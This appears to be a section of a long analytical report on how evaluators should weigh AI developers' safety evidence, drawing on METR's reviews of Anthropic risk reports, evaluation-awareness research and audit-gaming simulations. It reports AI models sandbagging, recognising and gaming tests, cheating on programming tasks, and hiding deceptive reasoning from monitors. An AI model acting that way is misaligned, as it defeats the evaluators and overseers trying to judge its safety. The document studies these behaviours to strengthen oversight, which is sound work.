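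Outsiders seldom know how many attempts a developer made, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts it would take for a result to lose its statistical support. For one third-place claim on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, it would take three. The main problem there was that, of 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down, 391 lacked support even before adjusting for selection.

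The table shows that one hidden retry is enough to bring the likelihood ratio below 2. If the verdict needs a ratio of at least 2, the evaluator therefore needs good evidence that there were no hidden retries. The evaluator and developer also need to agree on what counts as an attempt, because a developer might not count a reworded prompt or a new scoring rule, even though both provide another chance to pass.

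### A good record on small matters

An evaluator who can't see every attempt may rely on the developer's reputation for accuracy. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel explains why this can be risky. The receiver in his model depends on a sender who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. They deal with each other repeatedly, some dealings matter more than others, and the receiver later learns whether each report was true. An enemy can benefit from telling the truth while little is at stake, because each accurate report makes the receiver more likely to believe a later lie. When enough is at stake, the enemy lies, even though doing so sacrifices its reputation.

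Evaluators should place less trust in past accuracy as the stakes rise. Suppose an evaluator starts 70% confident that a developer is candid, then checks 20 minor figures and finds them all correct. A candid developer gets each figure right with probability 0.98, and a selective one with probability 0.90. If those are the only possibilities, the evaluator's confidence rises to 93%.

But suppose half of the selective developers are as careful as candid ones about minor figures and mislead only on important claims. Confidence in candour then rises only to 80%. The chance that the developer is selective but careful also rises slightly, from 15% to 17%, because such a developer is as likely as a candid one to get the 20 minor figures right. Checking more minor figures can't distinguish the two, so it can't raise confidence in candour above about 82%.

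Sobel's enemy is a single person with a plan, whereas hundreds of a company's employees may know about a safety test. Some of them would object to a deception, and a few might talk, so a company that spent years building a record of honesty in order to tell one large lie would be taking a considerable risk. But the calculation applies even without a plan. A company may report minor figures accurately because it has nothing to lose by doing so, then come under pressure when an honest figure would delay a release.

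The best evidence of candour therefore comes from occasions when honesty worked against the developer's interests. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggests asking how hard it would be for a company to send a signal without doing what the signal advertises. Almost any company can publish a list of ethical principles, but disclosing a failed test that postpones a profitable product is much harder to fake. Rosenstock also warns against assuming that a misleading signal is deliberate, since a company may not have intended to signal anything.

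The evaluator's notes on candour should therefore record how much each disclosure harmed the developer. A developer that has reported 20 minor figures accurately but disclosed nothing damaging may never have faced a difficult choice. It would be unfair to count that against the developer, but the evaluator still doesn't know how it would behave if it faced one.

### Checks that sometimes expose a false statement

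In Sobel's model, the receiver learns the truth after each dealing. A more realistic evaluator has imperfect checks, which miss some false statements and occasionally raise an alarm about a true one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, describe a model of this situation that Pawlick and others developed for computer security. A sender knows which of two things is true and makes a statement about it. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm if the statement is false than if it is true. The receiver considers both the statement and whether the detector raised an alarm before acting.

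If the sender would make the same reassuring statement whether or not it was true, only the detector's result is evidence. Suppose the detector catches 60% of false statements and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The absence of an alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, which would raise the receiver's confidence from 80% to 90%. An alarm would lower it from 80% to 40%.

The detector can also change what the sender says. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the receiver is nearly certain at the start, an alarm won't change the receiver's decision, so the sender can safely make the same statement whether or not it is true. If the receiver is less certain, an alarm does change the decision, and always making the same statement is no longer a stable strategy. The sender then mixes true and false statements, so the statements carry some information.

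A spot check does little to encourage honesty if the developer knows the evaluator will approve the model regardless. The evaluator should tell the developer in advance what will happen if a figure fails the check, but should not reveal which figures it will check until the check begins.

Spot checks can easily miss a false figure. If one of 40 figures in a report is false and the evaluator checks 10 at random, the chance of finding it is only 25%. A clean check therefore favours a fully accurate report over one with a single false figure by a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The evaluator can improve on this by checking the figures that matter most to the safety argument.

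The security model is also too pessimistic about most developers, so it is most useful as a worst case. Its sender always wants the receiver to be wrong, whereas a developer with a safe AI system wants the evaluator to reach the right conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a more hopeful version, in which senders lose more the further their claims stray from the truth. Over part of the range, senders still exaggerate, but predictably, so a receiver who understands their incentives can infer the truth. An evaluator might make a similar correction by comparing a developer's past forecasts with later results. If the developer's estimates of attack success rates have usually been half the real rates, the evaluator can double the next estimate.

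### Tests the model recognises

Even when evaluators run their own tests, a model may recognise them (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected a test and temporarily reduced a car's emissions. The software had no beliefs or desires in any ordinary sense, but the test still misled regulators about the car's emissions on the road.

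In one reported example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a test whose documentation stated that a high score in biology would prevent the model's deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then considered that this might be a test of ethical behaviour, and finally submitted the correct ones. The final answers were honest, but they are poor evidence of what the model would have done if the situation had seemed real.

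Needham, Edkins and colleagues also measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Models and humans both did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

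These scores show what models could do when someone asked them directly. A model might fail to notice a test when nobody raises the question, or notice it and behave no differently. The scores also come from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the scores apply to the model under review.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included the possibility that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model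 recognising tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

If a model recognises a test, its pass is weaker evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would behave better because it recognised the test. A safe model may also recognise the test, and it will behave as usual, so recognition isn't in itself a sign of danger.

### How much to discount a pass

Suppose that an unsafe model recognises half of the tests and passes 90% of those. It passes the rest with probability 0.3, as before, so its overall probability of passing is

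0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A safe model still passes with probability 0.9, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, half its previous value. The table shows how different recognition rates affect an evaluator who starts 80% confident.

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 92% | 36% |
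| 25% | 2.0 | 89% | 42% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 83% | 62% |
| All | 1.0 | 80% | 80% |

A fail remains informative at higher rates of test recognition than a pass does. Even if an unsafe model would recognise three quarters of the tests, a single fail lowers confidence by 18 percentage points, while a pass raises it by only 3.

Running more tests helps only if the model's recognition of one test is independent of its recognition of the others. If an unsafe model had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, ten passes would multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 58. But the tests may share a format or writing style that reveals the whole set. If an unsafe model is equally likely to recognise all the tests or none of them, ten passes multiply the odds by only 2. A hundred passes would do no better, because the evaluator can't rule out that the model recognised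 the whole set.

Kovařík and colleagues show how much the conclusions drawn from tests depend on assumptions about whether the model recognises them. In their example, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will release it only if it never deliberately writes insecure code. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances, passing all 1,000 tests reduces the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

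They then consider an assistant that behaves strategically but can't distinguish tests from real use. In the simplest version, it has about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. If the assistant can always recognise a test, the probability stays at 50%, although the company would see the same 1,000 clean results in all three cases.

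A model may also be able to recognise real use. Kovařík and colleagues find that if real use often contains something that could never appear in a test, additional tests may do nothing to reveal misalignment, even when they look realistic. Evaluators should therefore check for details of real use that the tests lack, as well as removing artificial details from the tests.

These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating their results as facts about real systems. They acknowledge the objection that companies may learn to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining an AI model's internals. But they reply that nobody yet knows how well these methods will work on more capable AI models, which might also learn to make internal evidence less informative.

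The discount works differently for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is the reassuring result. A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since a model can't easily score well without it. The evaluator should therefore discount low scores for possible sandbagging but accept high ones with little or no discount.

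Evaluators can only estimate how often a model recognises their tests. One method is to search its chain of thought for mentions of being tested. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 80 of 200 runs. It passes 76 of those 80 (95%) and 90 of the other 120 (75%). The overall pass rate is 83%, but 75% is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Even this figure could be too high, because the model may have recognised some tests without mentioning it. It could also be too low if the tests that were easiest to recognise were also easiest to pass.

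Training can make the chain of thought less useful for this purpose. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the signs while continuing the behaviour. The evaluator should ask whether the developer penalised the model during training for mentioning tests, because if it did, the absence of such mentions is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

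Selective reporting and test recognition can both weaken the same result. If the developer may have made three attempts and reported only a pass, and an unsafe model recognises half of the tests, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.07. An evaluator who was 80% confident that the model is safe should then move only to 81%. If a complete list of runs shows that the model passed at the first attempt, the ratio rises to 1.5 and confidence to 86%. Only tests that the model is less likely to recognise could justify the 92% that a ratio of 3 would give.

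## Checking the developer's answers during a review

During a review, a developer may answer dozens of questions and revise its risk report more than once. An evaluator can compare these answers and drafts with each other, with internal records, and with what employees say. A contradiction may expose a mistake in the safety argument, and the developer's response is good evidence of how candid it is.

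METR has described this work in detail in three reviews of Anthropic documents. The first, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The second, in March 2026, covered the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and the third, in May, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. METR agreed each time that the risk was very low, but it became less satisfied with Anthropic's evidence.

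### The assurance checklist

A developer knows many things about its model that no outside test would reveal. METR's assurance checklist lists the assumptions METR needs to make about these things, and the developer has to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain its answer. METR first used a checklist with OpenAI, for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, explained in an online comment that METR had removed the exact wording of the questions from its GPT-5 report, so the public couldn't judge them.

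For Opus 4, METR published the questions but not the answers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has a checklist of ten assumptions. Some concern sandbagging, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have caught it doing so. Others concern the chain of thought. METR wanted to know whether it was seeing the original text or a summary, and whether Anthropic had penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or scheming. A catch-all assumption is that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be.

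A false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse than an omission. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. But the person filling in the checklist may still give a wrong answer in good faith if they don't know what another team did during training.

### A reassuring answer that Anthropic corrected

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft of the report. After reading the draft and the checklist answers, METR asked for more detail on five points:

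- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it
- how Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) from one model to the next
- how far training had put pressure on the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on

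Anthropic supplied evidence on the monitors and the persona. It shared little about effective compute at first and more later, but METR couldn't directly verify the figures. Anthropic also said it had received no whistleblower reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy.

In its checklist answer to the question about the chain of thought, Anthropic had indicated that the training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic then revised parts of its risk report and later discussed the problem publicly in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

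This mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned a habit of leaving bad intentions out of its written reasoning, without planning to deceive anyone, and that pressure on the chain of thought made this more likely. The concern became one of the most serious in METR's final review and slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion.

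The correction is good evidence of candour. Anthropic looked for unfavourable evidence, found some, and reported it to a reviewer who probably couldn't have discovered it alone. The disclosure also weakened the company's argument.

But the correction is also a reason not to rely on Anthropic's first answers. The company gave a reassuring answer before it had looked thoroughly, and without METR's question the mistake might have reached the final report. The checklist had nine other assumptions. If each answer about them had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all nine were right would be only 13%. METR presumably asked about the points that worried it most, so the real error rate was probably lower. Even at 5%, the chance of nine correct answers would be 63%.

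After this exchange, METR had more reason to believe Anthropic's reports of what its investigations found, but less reason to accept a word like "negligible" without seeing the basis for it.

### Interviewing staff who haven't seen the answers

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to find out whether the company had misrepresented anything. Anthropic agreed, asked on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies between this employee's beliefs and what Anthropic had written.

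One interview can't establish much. If an employee has a 30% chance of contradicting a false answer and would never contradict a true one, an interview without a contradiction raises an evaluator's confidence in the answer from 80% to 85%. Five such interviews would raise it to 96% if each employee had an independent chance of knowing the truth.

However, employees often share the same mistaken belief. If everyone at Anthropic had assumed, without checking, that the training pressure was negligible, the evaluator would have heard the same mistake in ten interviews. Interviews are best at exposing a company that says one thing to the evaluator and another internally, but the evaluator needs the training records to find a mistake the whole company has made.

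METR's two requests also conflict somewhat. Once employees can read the company's answers, it is harder to find anyone to interview who hasn't seen them. An evaluator could avoid this by holding the interviews first and asking the company to circulate its answers afterwards.

### The Opus 4.6 review, from 11 February to 12 March 2026

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and shared a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then wrote a second review and submitted both reviews to Anthropic the next day for a check before publication. METR published them together on 12 March (METR, 2026).

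METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each disagreement by how much it affects the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue raises meaningful doubt about one of the supporting claims, but the conclusion still holds. A critical issue would probably change the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of its three reviews.

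After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues concerned Anthropic's claim that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic's argument mainly considered reinforcement learning, but such goals could also arise earlier, while a model learns from ordinary text or example answers. In its review of the February draft, METR "mostly" agreed with the claim, and in March it agreed fully. The other significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

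METR remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR thought this was probably more than double the rate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, but warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous.

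A comparison with the 2025 report also turned up a missing assumption. In 2025, Anthropic had stated that its assessment relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. A developer with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage than Anthropic would. The February draft of the Opus 4.6 report left this assumption out. METR rated the omission significant, and the assumption was still missing in March. Anthropic's list of routes to sabotage had also shrunk from nine to eight, with leaks intended to damage the developer no longer a separate entry. There may be a good reason for such a change, but an evaluator who reads only the latest report wouldn't know to ask about it.

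### A survey result of 0 out of 16

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees. According to its risk report, none of them believed that improved tools and software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the model's system card shows that three employees had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. The result became 0 out of 16 after Anthropic contacted these five.

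METR objected in March that this way of presenting the result somewhat overstated it, and that the five might have felt pressure to change their answers. METR still believed then that all five had changed them. In its next review, it received the list of survey questions and a description of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that these showed one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic believed that this person had been answering a different question, and had counted them as a no. The accurate result was therefore that fifteen employees had rated the chance below 50% and one hadn't given a direct answer.

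The survey had other faults. The lowest option was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same if every employee had put the chance at 40%. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy. The key question also appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought wording like this might lead people to understate the model's abilities.

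Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied higher risk. It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But some of the eleven who said no may have misunderstood the question too. Rechecking only the answers that implied higher risk is like repeating a test until the model passes. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by questioning all sixteen again, or an equal share of each group. In May, METR said it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

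METR was just as sceptical of a staff survey with less reassuring results. In November 2026, it published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In informal Slack polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's progress. An evaluator who questioned the method only when the answers were reassuring would also be biased.

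### An admitted flaw in an experiment

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that the model did much better than earlier ones on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work when instructed to. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported.

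METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act secretly and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes were reasonable, because the admission was reassuring about one danger but showed that a faulty experiment had got into the report.

The admission is weaker evidence of candour than the correction about the chain of thought, because it made the model look safer and so did Anthropic little harm. But the original error suggests carelessness more than selective reporting of favourable results, because it had made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. The best response would be to check how Anthropic ran its other experiments, starting with those the safety argument depends on most.

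### Why METR directs readers to its original reviews

METR began reviewing the section on automated research on 6 March 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, an original that assessed the report as it then stood and an update that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Featured Research* gives the publication date as 8 May.

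The update leaves out two issues. One was the miscounted survey answer, which METR had rated significant. The other was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic's report left out "modest", which made the survey result sound slightly stronger. The two versions therefore give readers quite different impressions of how Anthropic presented its evidence, because only the original's summary reports a significant issue.

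METR (2026) recommends the original review because it assesses the report as METR first received it. METR had given the same advice about the two Opus 4.6 reviews. The advice is sensible, particularly for a reader who wants to judge the developer. Almost any company will correct a miscount once a reviewer has found it, so the correction is weak evidence of how carefully the company checks its own work. A reader who wants to know how strong the safety argument is now should read the updated review as well.

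METR also removed the two issues before Anthropic published its corrections. It promised a further review if the final wording changed its opinion, but it would be safer to mark such an issue "correction promised" and remove it only when the correction appears.

Both versions conclude that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR objected that even if AI can't fully automate research, it might speed research up enough to be dangerous. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields. METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that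 Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research.

### Whether fewer issues mean a safer model

The number of issues fell in all three reviews. METR gives the figures for October 2025, and the 2026 figures are counts of the issues in its reviews.

| Review | Issues in the earlier version | Issues in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant |
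| March 2026 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |
| May 2026 | 4 minor, 5 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |

The number of issues could fall because the model is safer or because the developer has provided better evidence or improved the wording of its report. Nothing in the reviews suggests that any of the models became safer. The March review, for example, covered the same model before and after the revisions.

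The number of issues fell partly because Anthropic settled some of them in October 2025 by giving METR more information, verbally or in writing. The fall is also a net figure, since some of the 12 issues in the final October version were not in the earlier one.

The eight issues that METR removed in March were mostly about the text, and none had called for a new experiment. In two of them, METR objected only that Anthropic hadn't spelled out the reasoning behind a particular sentence. A developer can resolve a complaint like that by adding the reasoning or deleting the sentence, and neither changes the risk. Most of the significant issues that remained called for better evidence, such as a direct measurement of how well Opus 4.6 could reason without revealing its thoughts. Revision tends to remove the issues that are easiest to fix, so the ones that remain may be more serious on average than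 those in the first draft.

A cooperative developer would probably correct its report when asked even if its model were dangerous. The fall in the number of issues should therefore barely change an evaluator's confidence in the safety claim, though it shows that the developer takes criticism seriously.

The severity ratings can also mislead, because they depend on what the evaluator already believes. In May, METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't provide enough. The same weak survey counted as a significant issue instead of a critical one because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months. A model that a company uses only internally has no such record. An evaluator could prevent confusion by giving each issue two ratings, one for how badly it weakens the developer's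 own evidence and one for how much it affects the final conclusion.

### Redactions, and Anthropic's right to veto

A public reader sees less than the evaluator, so METR also reviews what the developer has removed from its report. It asks four questions about the redactions:

- What kind of information did the developer remove, and how much?
- Are the published reasons for removing it accurate?
- Is there a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
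- Does any of the missing information matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

In October 2025, METR found the redactions small and justified. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew nothing was missing elsewhere. METR still asked for a summary of how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but it did not include the estimate.

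The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing the redacted text would have done Anthropic some harm and the public little good, although the company could have released some information from one passage. METR also suggested a more accurate label for a redaction that Anthropic had attributed to "public safety reasons", because operational security was also a reason.

This kind of check covers only text that was once in the report. Anthropic also told METR many things in private messages, and METR didn't review whether the company should have made each of them public. A developer could therefore redact very little and still keep important evidence private by never putting it in the draft.

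The November 2026 study shows how much redactions can matter. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right decision. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with an assurance that companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Every review should include a statement like this, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction conceals a trade secret or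 the main reason for the verdict.

For the reviews of March and May 2026, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication altogether, but didn't use it. The only redaction to either review was in March, when METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact a review but not block it.

An unused veto can still affect what an evaluator writes, because the evaluator knows that a harsh review might never appear. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If METR had then published nothing, people could have suspected that Anthropic had blocked the review. Anthropic also let METR publish the May review, which was critical. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both reviews, so nobody knows whether the company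 would have let METR publish a finding that the risk was high.

A company can also avoid criticism if nobody asks for a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't.

### A procedure for checking answers

The evaluator should send the checklist as soon as the review begins and ask who answered each question and what they looked at. In 2025, Anthropic had about two months between its first draft and the last version that METR reviewed, which left time to investigate the chain of thought and revise the report. If METR had raised its questions in the final week, it might have had to choose between accepting the first answer and delaying publication.

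The evaluator should ask for the records behind any answer that the safety argument depends on, because an accurate figure can still leave out important data. For example, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR calculated a higher figure, 1.9, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Interviews should come next, before employees have read the company's answers. The evaluator should choose some of the interviewees instead of relying on volunteers, and include people who did the work in question. Asking each of them an open question, such as how the company trained the chain of thought, helps because an employee who hears the official answer first may agree with it.

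The evaluator should also keep every draft and compare each one with the one before it and with the developer's report on its previous model. It can compare checklists in the same way. METR could compare OpenAI's updated answers about GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier ones because it had first asked the questions for its Frontier Risk Report. If an answer has changed, the evaluator can ask whether the model changed or the earlier answer was wrong.

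Finally, the evaluator needs a log of why it closed each issue. METR already labels issues that it dropped because of private correspondence, so readers know they can't check the reason themselves. The log below applies the same idea to five issues from METR's 2026 reviews.

| Issue | First rating | Later rating | Reason for the change | Can readers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks might have rewarded the model for seeking power | Significant | Minor | Anthropic shared results from automated scans and human checks | No |
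| Unclear whether the model writes down its reasoning when it cheats | Minor | Removed | Anthropic told METR that it generally does | No |
| The survey summary miscounted a missing answer | Significant | Removed | METR expected Anthropic to correct it | Once the correction appears |
| The argument about dangerous goals considered mainly reinforcement learning | Significant | Removed | Anthropic revised its report | Yes |
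| No direct measurement of how well the model can hide its reasoning | Significant | Significant | No change | Not applicable |

The log should also distinguish between what the developer showed the evaluator and what it only said. For the training tasks, Anthropic gave METR the results of its scans and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff had then given a basic check by hand. For the model's reasoning about cheating, METR relied on a written statement from Anthropic. If METR later doubted Anthropic's candour, it should reopen the question of the model's reasoning first.

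## Scheduling repeated checks and deciding when to raise an alarm

After releasing a model, a developer may send an evaluator new figures every few months for as long as the model is in use, such as the share of simulated attacks its monitoring system caught. Evaluators rarely have the staff to check every report against the underlying records, so they have to choose which ones to check. They also have to decide how large a discrepancy should count as a warning.

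### Five ways to mislead over many rounds

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. They set the rounds six months apart, like the reports that EU law requires from large online platforms. A higher figure looks better, and the true figure drifts up or down by chance. When the auditor checks a round, it compares the reported figure with the true one and flags any gap larger than the 95% margin of error. The simulated company uses one of five strategies:

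- It reports the figure from two rounds earlier, which delays bad news.
- It adds 5 percentage points to every figure.
- It calculates the figure in five different ways and reports the highest.
- When the true figure falls below 40%, it bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points.
- It reports honestly in rounds that the auditor will check and adds 5 points in all the others.

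The auditor also has five policies. It can check one round, every third round, or four rounds chosen at random. Under the fourth policy, it checks every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, it starts with two scheduled checks and, after finding a gap of more than 4 points, checks every remaining round. The table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report, with runs that had no detection counted as 12.

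| Company's strategy | One check | Every third round | Four random rounds | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Constant overstatement | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best of five metrics | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Shrinking sample | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Honest only when checked | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

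All of these data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the sizes of the samples and overstatements so that each strategy would have an effect, and didn't fit them to any company's record, so the results can't show how often real companies use these strategies. The simulation also gives the auditor the exact true figure, which a real evaluator would usually have to estimate.

The delay strategy is probably more dangerous than the table suggests. In the simulation the true figure is as likely to rise as to fall, so an old figure is sometimes worse than the current one. If a safeguard steadily weakened as attackers learned to beat it, an old figure would always be better than the current one.

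In the simulation, a company that always overstates its figures keeps doing so after the auditor flags it, and the false figures go uncorrected in every round that nobody checks. A flag is useful only if someone then corrects the figures, including those from earlier rounds.

### Keeping the schedule secret

Even the random schedule failed against the company that was honest only when checked, because Burnat and Davidson told the company in advance which rounds the auditor had drawn. They then repeated the experiment with the draw kept secret. In all 30 runs, the auditor caught a company that overstated every figure, after an average of 1.3 rounds. It also caught a company that guessed the schedule and was honest in the rounds it expected the auditor to check, after an average of 2.1 rounds. They tried only these two strategies against a secret schedule.

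Secrecy works much better against repeated misreporting than against a single false report. Suppose an evaluator secretly picks 4 of 12 rounds at random, and a check always exposes a false figure. A developer that misreports in one round escapes with probability 8/12, or 67%. If it misreports in four rounds, it escapes only if the evaluator checks none of them, which has probability

(8/12) × (7/11) × (6/10) × (5/9) ≈ 14%.

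A developer may need to submit only one false report, for instance just before a major release. The evaluator should therefore always check the reports that important decisions depend on, and check a random sample of the others.

A fixed number of checks has another weakness, which the benchmark doesn't test. A developer that knows there will be four checks can count them, then misreport without risk after the fourth. There is a 67% chance that at least one round will remain at that point. The evaluator can prevent this by deciding separately in each round whether to check, with a one in three chance of doing so. A developer that misreports in four rounds is then slightly more likely to have none of them checked (a 20% chance), but it never knows in advance that a round will go unchecked.

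The evaluator can keep the dates secret and still announce how much checking to expect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that checks whether companies have removed people's personal data from trained models. The regulator cares about compliance and its own finances, meaning fines minus the cost of checks. In the model, it always does better overall by announcing the number of checks in advance. But if it gives enough weight to its finances, it commits to fewer checks and the company removes the data less thoroughly. AI safety evaluators don't collect fines, so this result may not apply to them, but it is still a warning that a policy can save the evaluator money and weaken compliance.

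An evaluator who announces which risks it will concentrate on can also distort a developer's safety work. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, give an example with three equally large harms, where the developer puts most effort into whatever the audit observes best. When the audit treats the harms equally, each falls to 84% of its original level. When it concentrates on the first, that harm falls to 69%, but the other two fall only to 95%. This could be a good trade, since the example treats the first harm as three times as important. But an evaluator who looked only at the first harm would overestimate the improvement. This model is also theoretical, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way.

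### How a small sample hides an overstatement

Checking every round wouldn't catch the company that shrinks its sample. The 95% margin of error for a reported rate p based on n cases is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

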